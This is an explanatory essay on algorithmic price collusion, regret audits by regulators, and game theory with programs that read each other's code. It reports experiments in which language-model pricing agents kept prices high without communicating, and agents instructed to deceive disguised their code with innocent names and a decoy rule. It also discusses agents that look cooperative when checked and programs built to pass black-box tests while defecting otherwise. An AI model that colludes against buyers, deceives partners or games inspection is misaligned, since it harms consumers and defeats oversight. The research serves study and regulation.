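Buyers pay more when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, so competition law tries to keep sellers in something like the mutual defection of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Vending-Bench Arena agents arranged their truces by email, which a prosecutor could have read. Pricing software that only tracks rivals' prices leaves no such record, yet prices may still rise. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning agents can learn to keep prices high and punish undercutting without communicating. A study of real markets, cited in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), found that among German petrol stations with a single local rival, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

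### Why the law looks for an agreement

American courts now generally require proof of an express agreement before they hold sellers liable for fixing prices, as Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. The Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion, or silent coordination, is "not in itself unlawful". Courts struggle to distinguish it from independent decisions by sellers who watch each other. It is also hard to forbid, because a judge cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

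Courts have more evidence to consider when competitors share pricing software. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports a July 2026 ruling by a federal appeals court on a claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests alleged that the hotels fed private data on rates and occupancy into one pricing program and followed its recommendations about nine times in ten. The court found the claim plausible because software can help rivals coordinate even if they never talk directly. The Justice Department makes a similar argument in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that an official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

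Both cases involve rivals' private data passing through one supplier. The problem is harder when two sellers use separate programs with access only to public prices. A regulator could read the programs, but a neural network's behavior is hard to predict from its code. A regulator could also run them on simulated markets, but a program may behave differently there, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Hartline and colleagues propose checking only what each seller did in the actual market.

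### Could the seller have charged a better price?

Under their proposal, a seller passes if its *calibrated regret* is low. To calculate this, take all the rounds in which the seller posted a particular price, and find how much more it would have earned by posting some other price in all of them, with its rivals' prices left as they were. Repeat this for every price the seller used, add up the gains and divide by the number of rounds:

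$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price posted in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ is what price $p$ would have earned in that round, and $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two sellers compete for ten buyers a day. Their goods cost them nothing, and they charge whole dollars. The cheaper seller gets all ten buyers, and they split the buyers if their prices are equal.

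| Both charge | Each earns | Best alternative for one seller | Calibrated regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 20 | 30, at $3 | 10 |
| $3 | 15 | 20, at $2 | 5 |
| $2 | 10 | 10, at $1 | 0 |
| $1 | 5 | None | 0 |

Two sellers fail the test if they both charge $4 and pass if they both charge $1. They also pass at $2, but only because prices are in whole dollars. If cents were allowed, either seller could charge $1.99 and earn almost twice as much.

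A seller can pass the test no matter what its rival does. If one seller charges $3 while the other stays at $4, the first earns 30 and passes. The second earns nothing when it could have earned 20 by charging $2, so it fails, even if it is merely incompetent. Hartline and colleagues accept this because software that would pass is readily available to any seller who wants to make money. Their reasoning is fair for companies that already use pricing software, but less so for a small shop that rarely changes its prices.

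By design, the audit does not account for how rivals would react. A seller charging $4 may be right that undercutting would start a price war, and an algorithm with low policy regret would take this into account. For that reason, Hartline and colleagues consider such algorithms problematic for pricing. If every seller has low calibrated regret, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each seller's price is a best response given what that price indicates about the others' prices.

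### Why one fixed price is the wrong comparison

A test based on ordinary regret, which compares a seller's earnings with what the seller would have earned by charging a single fixed price, would be easier to pass. But it can miss collusion by a seller who knows something about demand. Suppose half the days are busy, when buyers will pay up to $4, and half are quiet, when they will pay only $2. Seller B always charges $4. Seller A can tell which days are busy, charges $4 on those and $2 on quiet days, and earns $20 every day.

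A's ordinary regret is zero because no fixed price would have earned it more. At $3 it would have earned 30 on busy days and nothing on quiet ones, and at $2 the same 20 every day. But if A had charged $3 instead of $4 and kept charging $2 on quiet days, it would have earned 10 more on every busy day, so its calibrated regret is 5 a day. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example with continuous demand.

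B would fail either test here, but in some markets both sellers can pass a test of ordinary regret despite high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, using a market with steady demand and no private information. One seller uses a common type of no-regret algorithm that favours whichever prices have earned most so far. The other seller can exploit this to keep both prices high for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have low ordinary regret.

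### Prices never tried and costs nobody knows

A regulator can see how much a seller sold at the price it posted, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller's software to choose prices partly at random and log the probabilities. If the software had a one in twenty chance of choosing a price, each sale at that price counts twenty times in the audit's estimates. Every price must have some chance of being chosen in every round, which is inconvenient for a seller that never wants to charge $3.00 instead of $2.99.

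The 2025 version drops that requirement. If the seller had no chance of charging a given price, the regulator assumes the demand at that price that is least favourable to the seller and consistent with the data. The regret calculated this way is the seller's *pessimistic calibrated regret*. Suppose a seller always charges $1 and sells to five buyers. The regulator can't rule out that all five would have paid $4. To pass the test, the seller must sometimes charge $2 and show that nobody buys, which implies that nobody would buy at higher prices either.

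Both versions need a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the software posts each at least 1 per cent of the time, and the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence about regret of a tenth of the top price. Under the bound proved by Hartline and colleagues, about 1.7 billion rounds are enough. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues concede that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

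Hidden costs are a more serious problem. The regulator knows only a range of possible costs, and a seller passes if any cost in that range would make its regret low. In the ten-buyer market, suppose the sellers who both charge $4 appear to pay $2 for each item. Each would then seem to earn $10 whether it kept its price at $4 or undercut to $3 and sold to everyone, so their collusion would look like competition between sellers with higher costs.

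This can happen even if nobody lies. Hartline and colleagues ran two simple Q-learning sellers 100 times, for a million rounds each time, and gave each seller its true cost (0.1 and 0.2). The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of their best equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 if its cost were 0.3. If the test allowed regret of up to 0.006, the seller would pass whenever the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was possible.

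Their answer draws on two traditions in American competition law. A *per se* rule bans a practice outright, while the *rule of reason* requires a court to examine the particular market. They want the audit to work as a per se rule, with costs investigated under the rule of reason where the range is wide. They also suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. The log would expose a seller who entered a false cost if somebody checked the entry against the seller's invoices.

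### High prices without threats

Economists have usually held that sellers can collude only if each expects to be punished for undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes two sellers who reach high prices without that threat. In its model, costs are zero and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Prices run from 0 to 1 and buyers will pay any of them, so a monopolist would charge 1, while competition would bring the price close to 0.

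The first seller adopts any no-regret algorithm. In the simplest case, the second seller draws a price at random from the whole range in every round and never reacts to anything. The rest follows from the learner's own search for profit:

1. At price $p$, the learner makes a sale whenever the random price is higher, which happens with probability $1-p$. It therefore expects to earn $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5.
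2. The learner settles at 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round on average.
3. The random seller wins when its price is below 0.5. That happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 a round.
4. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

The random seller posts high prices often enough that the learner does better by charging more and losing some sales. With better-chosen odds, the learner earns about the same at every price from roughly 0.37 upwards, but slightly more near the top of the range. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best odds numerically for up to 200 price levels. With these odds, each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 of the monopoly price.

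The general theorem is weaker. It covers any second seller who does at least as well as random pricing would, but it guarantees that seller only about 1 per cent of the monopoly revenue. The outcome also depends on how the second seller behaves. If both sellers use standard methods such as multiplicative weights, prices in this market fall to the competitive level.

The learner can have low calibrated regret throughout and pass the audit, but the random seller fails badly. It earned 0.125 a round, when a steady price just below 0.5 would have earned almost 0.5 against the learner's actual prices. If it had switched to that price, the learner would have lowered its prices too, but the audit doesn't account for that response. Hartline and colleagues reply along these lines that the regulator would catch the second seller, since prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers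 have low calibrated regret.

The reply is correct, but it means that requiring only one seller to pass does not protect buyers. Regulators would have to audit every seller and penalise even one who made no agreement, threatened nobody and never looked at a rival's price. A legislature could decide to do that, but it would be a large change from present law.

### Four language models in one market

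Lee tested whether language models from different developers keep prices high when they cannot communicate. Four firms each sold a similar product that cost 1.00 to make. The models were the cheapest from four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each model had to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself two short notes. The prompt did not mention coordination or undercutting.

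Lee ran 20 simulations of 200 rounds for each of eleven four-firm markets: four in which every firm used the same model, six in which two firms used one model and two used another, and one in which each firm used a different model. The collusion index below is 0 if firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the cartel profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05.

| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
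| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the cartel price. They cut prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, so prices tended to stay at the level they had reached. After that, Gemini answered a new undercut with a cut of its own only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude 18 per cent. Punishment was therefore rare, though fear of it may have helped deter price cuts. The phrase "price war" appears in a quarter of Gemini's notes and half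 of DeepSeek's.

Lee did not calculate calibrated regret, but the demand formula gives a good idea of how these firms would do on the test. Four firms charging the cartel price would fail, because each earns 0.20 a round and could earn 0.34 by cutting its own price to 1.50. The GPT firms would also fail, but for a different reason. At their average price of 2.62, each would earn only about 0.10, and one that dropped to 2.05 would earn about 0.42. Their notes almost never mention cooperation, so a court looking for an agreement would find nothing, even though their customers fared about as badly as under a cartel.

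In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini kept prices up, charging 1.85 on average to DeepSeek's 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. Lee points out that a law aimed at whoever led prices up would target a firm that gained relatively little, while a law aimed at whoever profited would target a follower. The audit avoids this choice because firms using either model would fail it. At those average prices, a firm using either model would have earned more in the round by cutting its price to 1.50.

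The results for particular pairings are uncertain. In Lee's main test, none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a second test also supports the low index in the market with one of each. Lee used one prompt and small models with little reasoning, so stronger models may price quite differently.

### Shared models and shared information

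Rivals may also use the same model, which can hurt the other side of the market even if each firm's conduct, viewed alone, looks unchanged. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. That bid averages 2/3 if the bidders act independently, but 1/2 if they always bid the same amount. The seller loses a quarter of the revenue on average, although each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases.

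In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a regret audit may miss this too. Honest bids vary in unexplained ways, which already produces some regret, and in their simulations the link between bidders added no more. An audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders would then also pass linked ones, though they only conjecture that this holds in general. They also tested 20 language models as bidders. The unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and practically zero between different models. A link that weak would probably cost the seller very little.

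Some legislators have tried to stop algorithms from passing information to each other, even implicitly. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise recent laws in California and New York for this. They prove that, for a broad class of algorithms that adjust gradually, there are games in which players cannot learn with low calibrated regret without their moves revealing useful information about each other. A ban on all such information would therefore rule out some algorithms that compete properly. However, the proof relies on specially constructed games. In some simple pricing games, common algorithms do settle on a Nash equilibrium, where a seller's own price gives no useful information about its rivals' prices.

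## Programs that read each other's source code

A regret audit comes too late for buyers who have already paid, and a rival has nothing to inspect when the truce is over next month's prices. Game theorists have also studied the opposite case, in which each side sees exactly how the other will decide before either acts.

In this version of the cap game, Bill and Rose each submit a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's full source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this set-up in 2004. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither owner could get more by changing only their own program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that defect whatever they read are still in equilibrium. But cooperation can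 now be an equilibrium too.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves this compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical, character for character, and otherwise defects. If Bill submits this program, Rose's payoff depends on what she submits:

- **The same program:** both cooperate, and she gets 2.
- **A different program that defects against Bill's:** both defect, and she gets 1.
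- **A different program that cooperates with Bill's:** she gets 0.

Any deviation therefore earns her at most 1 instead of 2. In the original game she could switch to defecting without changing Bill's action, but here switching programs changes his action too. Neither program has to see the other act first, because each reads the other's rule.

The texts must match exactly, so an extra space or a renamed variable turns cooperation into defection. If Bill and Rose each wrote a copy-matching program on their own, they would almost certainly write it differently and get 1 each. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) cites earlier researchers who considered the test too fragile for practical use.

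### Running the other program

A more flexible program could find out what the other program does by running it. But if both programs do this, Bill's runs Rose's, which runs Bill's, and so on, and neither ever outputs an action.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) credits Caspar Oesterheld with a way to use chance to keep programs from simulating each other forever. Suppose each program cooperates outright one time in ten, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. Each simulation then has a one in ten chance of being the last, so the chain ends after ten runs on average. The last program cooperates, and every program further up the chain copies it. If Rose switches to a program that always defects, she gets 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

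A program can also avoid the regress by simulating its opponent against a simpler program. One program studied by Duclaux and colleagues cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. This test can fail because the opponent may treat the program running it differently from the simpler one. A second program in their collection, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate even with a defector, passes the first program's test and then defects against it.

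### Looking for a proof

Critch and colleagues study a program that searches every proof up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". An easier name to remember is "the cautious program".

If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit a program that cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. How the opponent's code is written doesn't matter, as long as the proof is short enough to find. No method can work out what every possible program will do, so this program will defect against some opponents that would have cooperated.

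The outcome is less obvious when two cautious programs meet, because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 per cent expected both programs to defect. They usually reasoned that a proof would have to show that one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on forever, so no finite proof could exist.

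Both programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $C$ be the statement "both programs cooperate", and let $\Box C$ mean "$C$ has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if a proof system can prove $\Box C \to C$ ("if $C$ has a proof, then $C$ is true"), it can prove $C$ itself.

The condition holds here, as anyone can check by reading the code. If a short proof of $C$ exists, each program will find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate. Nobody needs to know yet whether such a proof exists. Leaving proof lengths aside, the rest of the argument goes like this:

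1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence $S$ that refers to itself and means "If $S$ has a proof, then both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose $S$ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the proof system can also prove that $S$ has a proof. Combining this with $S$ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each finds it and cooperates.
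4. Steps 2 and 3 together establish that if $S$ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what $S$ means, so $S$ now has a proof.
5. Since $S$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The argument uses only the way the programs would respond to a proof, and never assumes that they cooperate. The whole argument can also be written out inside the proof system, where it is the proof that both programs are searching for. Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs have a maximum length.

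A single self-referring sentence thus replaces the kind of endless checking that Regan's procedure had to cut short. Whiff and Poof could both hold back and still keep their conditional promises. The proof search rules out that outcome, so two cautious programs with enough room for the proof must cooperate.

Two cautious programs are also in program equilibrium. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so an owner who switches to another program can't get a payoff of 3, and the best available is still 2.

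Löb's theorem can produce defection just as easily. The mirror image of the cautious program is a "trusting" program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Yet two trusting programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations that are about to open their inner workings to each other. If the organisations have been cooperating mainly because neither understood the other well enough to predict defection, openness may make defection a self-fulfilling prophecy. They would do better to adopt something like the cautious rule first.

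The proof search is a practical obstacle because the time needed to try every string of characters in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the maximum length. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't matter to the theorem, so a designer could put the known proof first and two cautious programs would finish almost at once. This works for expected partners, but dealing with an unfamiliar program would still require a cleverer search.

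### What a computer has checked

Critch and colleagues left ten open problems, including what happens when the cautious program meets the trusting one. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem for a specific proof system, ordinary arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. They designed the system so that exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The solution is short:

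1. The cautious program searches for a proof that the trusting one will cooperate. The trusting program searches for a proof that the cautious one will defect.
2. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns the first search into the second, so either both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, the cautious program would cooperate and the trusting one would defect. That is impossible, because the cautious program never cooperates with a defector.
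4. So both searches fail, and each program falls back on its default. The cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates.

The table gives the row program's score under the standard payoffs when the maximum proof length is large:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cautious | Trusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
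| **Cautious** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Trusting** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trusting program does badly against the cautious one, even though it would never defect against a program it had proved would cooperate. A program that always cooperates does better against the cautious one because its cooperation is easy to prove.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an example from the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and had said that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If it is allowed long enough proofs, it defects against every opponent. Finding a proof of the conditional makes the program defect, so "if I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true whatever the opponent does. Since a proof of the conditional would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

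These results are proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. People designed the definitions, and a reader has to check ten of them to be sure the theorems are about the intended programs.

Some questions remain open because it can be hard to prove that a proof search has failed. The cautious program cooperates with unconditional cooperators even though it could get 3 by defecting against them. A "prudent" version cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a prudent program with limited proof length exists, but whether two of them cooperate with each other is still open. The answer depends on whether each can prove, within its own limit, that a search by the other fails. Duclaux and colleagues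 connect this question with an unsolved problem about how long such proofs have to be.

An equilibrium is also only one possible result, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the higher-scoring kinds became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation under one answer to the unsolved problem, and about 96 per cent did under the other. The cautious program was present in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found.

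### Language models as authors and readers

People have found it hard to write programs that understand other programs. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants' programs received each other's source code. According to Glass, the attempts to analyse it went so badly that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models can read code far better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the code didn't include the strategy's name, and 84 per cent when random characters replaced every name in the code.

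A model's predictions could be accurate enough to sustain cooperation even in a single round. Suppose Bill's program cooperates whenever a model judges that Rose's program will, and the model is right 88 per cent of the time, whether her program cooperates or defects. Under the standard payoffs, Rose gets 1.76 on average if her program cooperates and 1.24 if it defects, and cooperating is better for her whenever the model's accuracy is above 75 per cent. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a model.

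In their next experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models a reason to do so. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 played both sides of two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. Each coin gives a point to whoever picks it up, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. The models wrote new programs ten times in each run, after seeing their opponent's previous program. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing.

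Each model had one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so with deception where that helped. The deceptive agents tried to make their code look simpler or more harmless than it was. One planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind innocent-sounding function names and a decoy rule. But the program it wrote left out the decoy, and a careful reader could have seen the prediction step.

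The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents in either game, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximise their score did best. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, the score-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive agents.

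Reading code probably didn't produce much of the cooperation. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which works without access to code.

In a smaller test, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Their texts differed, so a strict check for identical code would have failed. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over 20-round games, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. However, the similarity test may have contributed little here too, because the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on something like tit-for-tat.

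In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the language model, again o4-mini, reads the other agent's program before the game, so the program that plays does not have to read anything. The model writes a program that should be the best response to the other agent's, then revises it using error messages and scores from trial games. The other side then gets its turn.

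The tests covered only tasks where the agents had no reason to defect. In three small games with shared payoffs, the agents quickly found the best joint result. In a harder task, collecting food together on a grid, their performance fluctuated and declined in the later stages. Good first guesses probably contributed to the successes, because best responses alone can leave two agents stuck at the worse equilibrium, like Whiff and Poof when both hold back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the result would depend on the other agent's program. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, but the best response to the cautious program is to cooperate in a way it can prove.

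In Glass, players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. A language model works out what one player's strategy implies for the recipient's, and that player then decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that always kept the money came last and the one that always shared came second to last. Rewording a strategy breaks cooperation under copy-matching but need not do so here, though the model can misread a cooperative strategy as selfish.

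### The code shown and the code run

All of this assumes that each side will run the code it shows. In the experiments, the researchers ran everything themselves, so no player could show one program and use another. Two companies would need some way to guarantee this to each other. The guarantee would also have to cover anything outside the source code that affects the result, such as a settings file or a remote service the program calls.

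The other side must also be able to understand the code. A one-line program, "ask the language model what to do", is easy to read, but reading it doesn't show what the program will do. Publishing the model's weights would not help much. Besides the problem of size, Lin and colleagues point out that networks with very different weights can behave identically, because reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Copy-matching would not recognise two such networks as equivalent, and nobody knows how to find a useful proof about either of them.

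Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, do analyse agents made of numbers, but they assume the difficulty away. In their simplest model, agent $i$ has a single parameter $\theta_i$ and cooperates with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the partner's parameter and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's. If both agents start near an even chance of cooperating and each adjusts its own parameter to raise its own score, they move towards cooperation when $\gamma$ is above a threshold. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is one half, the same figure as for agents that treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's.

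The model assumes that each agent has full access to the other's parameter and responds to it in a fixed, known way. When Todorov and colleagues had the agents start with no response to each other and learn how to respond, the agents did not reliably learn to cooperate.

A language model can write a short program and let that program act for it, as Kimi K2 did. Its partner then has to understand only the program, not the opaque model. This is feasible for ten rounds of a game with two actions, but it would be much harder for a shopkeeping agent that answers emails and sets prices for a year, because most of that agent's decisions need the model itself.

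## Inspection that is partial, noisy or missing

Programs that read each other's source code have complete information about how the other will decide. A company dealing with another company's agent usually has far less, perhaps some test results, a record of past deals or a leaked message. Sometimes that is enough for cooperation, depending on the payoffs and on how the inspecting side would react to what it finds.

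### When a plan may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) describes two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a little by suing and loses a lot if it is sued, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan may leak in time for the other firm to change its own. Halpern and Pass call such players *translucent*.

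Take the standard payoffs, and suppose Bill expects Rose to cooperate unless she learns that he plans to defect, in which case she will defect too. If his plan leaks with probability $e$, defecting gives him on average

$$e \times 1 + (1-e) \times 3 = 3 - 2e.$$

An agent gets 2 points from cooperating, so cooperating is better than defecting when the leak rate $e$ is above one half. The threshold is lower when a lone defector gets less. If it got 2.2 points instead of 3, cooperating would be better at any leak rate above one in six.

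Rose may also mistake a plan to cooperate for a plan to defect. If she does so with probability $f$, cooperating gives Bill only $2(1-f)$, and he does better by cooperating only if $e$ exceeds $f$ by more than one half. A detector that catches 70 per cent of defectors but accuses 30 per cent of cooperators therefore leaves him better off defecting.

Program equilibrium requires each side to know the other's program, whereas here Bill only needs to believe that Rose might find out and would react. He may even think his guilt would show on his face. The theory's drawback is that it allows cooperation without predicting it. Halpern and Pass prove that common belief in rationality, if it persists even when a player switches actions, rules out an action only if its best result is worse than another action's worst result. Cooperation survives because it gives 2 at best, while defecting gives 1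 at worst. Defection also survives, and what rational players do depends on how each expects the other to react.

### Recognising who will cooperate

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies similar reasoning to lasting dispositions. His constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they take to be of the same kind, while straightforward maximisers always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Which type does better depends on three numbers:

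- $p$ is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- $q$ is the chance that a constrained maximiser is fooled when it meets a straightforward one, and gets exploited.
- $r$ is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

In all other meetings, both defect and get 1. Under the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser gains 1 point over mutual defection when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1 when it gets exploited, so it expects $1 + rp - (1-r)q$. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 points when it exploits someone, so it expects $1 + 2rq$. The constrained maximiser does better when

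$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+r}{r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them. If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 11, because they rarely meet each other and often meet exploiters. The first company to deploy a cooperative agent in a market full of exploiters therefore needs the best detection. When nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, the required ratio falls to about 2. If constrained maximisers also always recognise each other, an exploiter must go undetected less than half the time, the same threshold as for Bill's leaking plan.

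Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, reads constrained maximisation as a form of "team reasoning", in which people ask what they should do together. He thinks the same reasoning would also suit games like the one with Whiff and Poof's buttons. Gauthier had treated games where interests coincide separately, relying on ordinary individual rationality plus a rule favouring the best equilibrium.

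Critics of Gauthier object that a self-interested person would do best to look like a constrained maximiser without being one, winning other people's cooperation and still getting the extra point for defecting. Gauthier replied that people are not opaque enough to keep this up reliably, and that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at spotting frauds. His reply matters because if frauds are taken for constrained maximisers as often as real ones are, $p/q$ in the formula is 1, and constrained maximisation loses however common it is.

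Whether the reply works depends on how hard it is to fake a disposition. Most people find it hard to hide what they are like from those who know them well, but a learned agent may find it much easier, since training can reward it for looking cooperative when somebody is checking.

### Seeing part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to cases between full transparency and none. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew it was facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least its *caution level*. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, the total must be at least 80 per cent.

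Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of information are useless. If each owner can replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the owner prefers, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example. If Rose sees only how Bill's program responds to a set of test inputs, Bill can submit a program that passes every test and defects on any other input.

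They then gave the eight kinds of program from their simulations, including the cautious one, only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. It was hard to tell apart programs that behaved alike in one version and programs with similar code in another.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. With less caution, however, even the cautious program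 can be exploited by an opponent that resembles a cooperative one.

These thresholds apply to this set of eight programs, which every player knew in advance. A company that meets an unfamiliar agent has no such list. The results also assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

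### Testing a partner that can randomise

A partner can also make tests less useful by acting partly at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study this with a trust game in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does and the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If the robot defects, it keeps her money. If she walks out instead of lending, neither gains anything. Before deciding, Alice may pay $2,000 to simulate the robot.

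If the simulation reveals exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both gain. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob sometimes sends a robot that defects. But if the robot uses random numbers that Alice can't predict, the simulation shows her only the odds, and the benefit disappears:

1. Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that does so 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still lend.
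2. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3 per cent, where lending just breaks even for her.
3. At that rate Alice can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate.
4. Without simulation Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice walks out.

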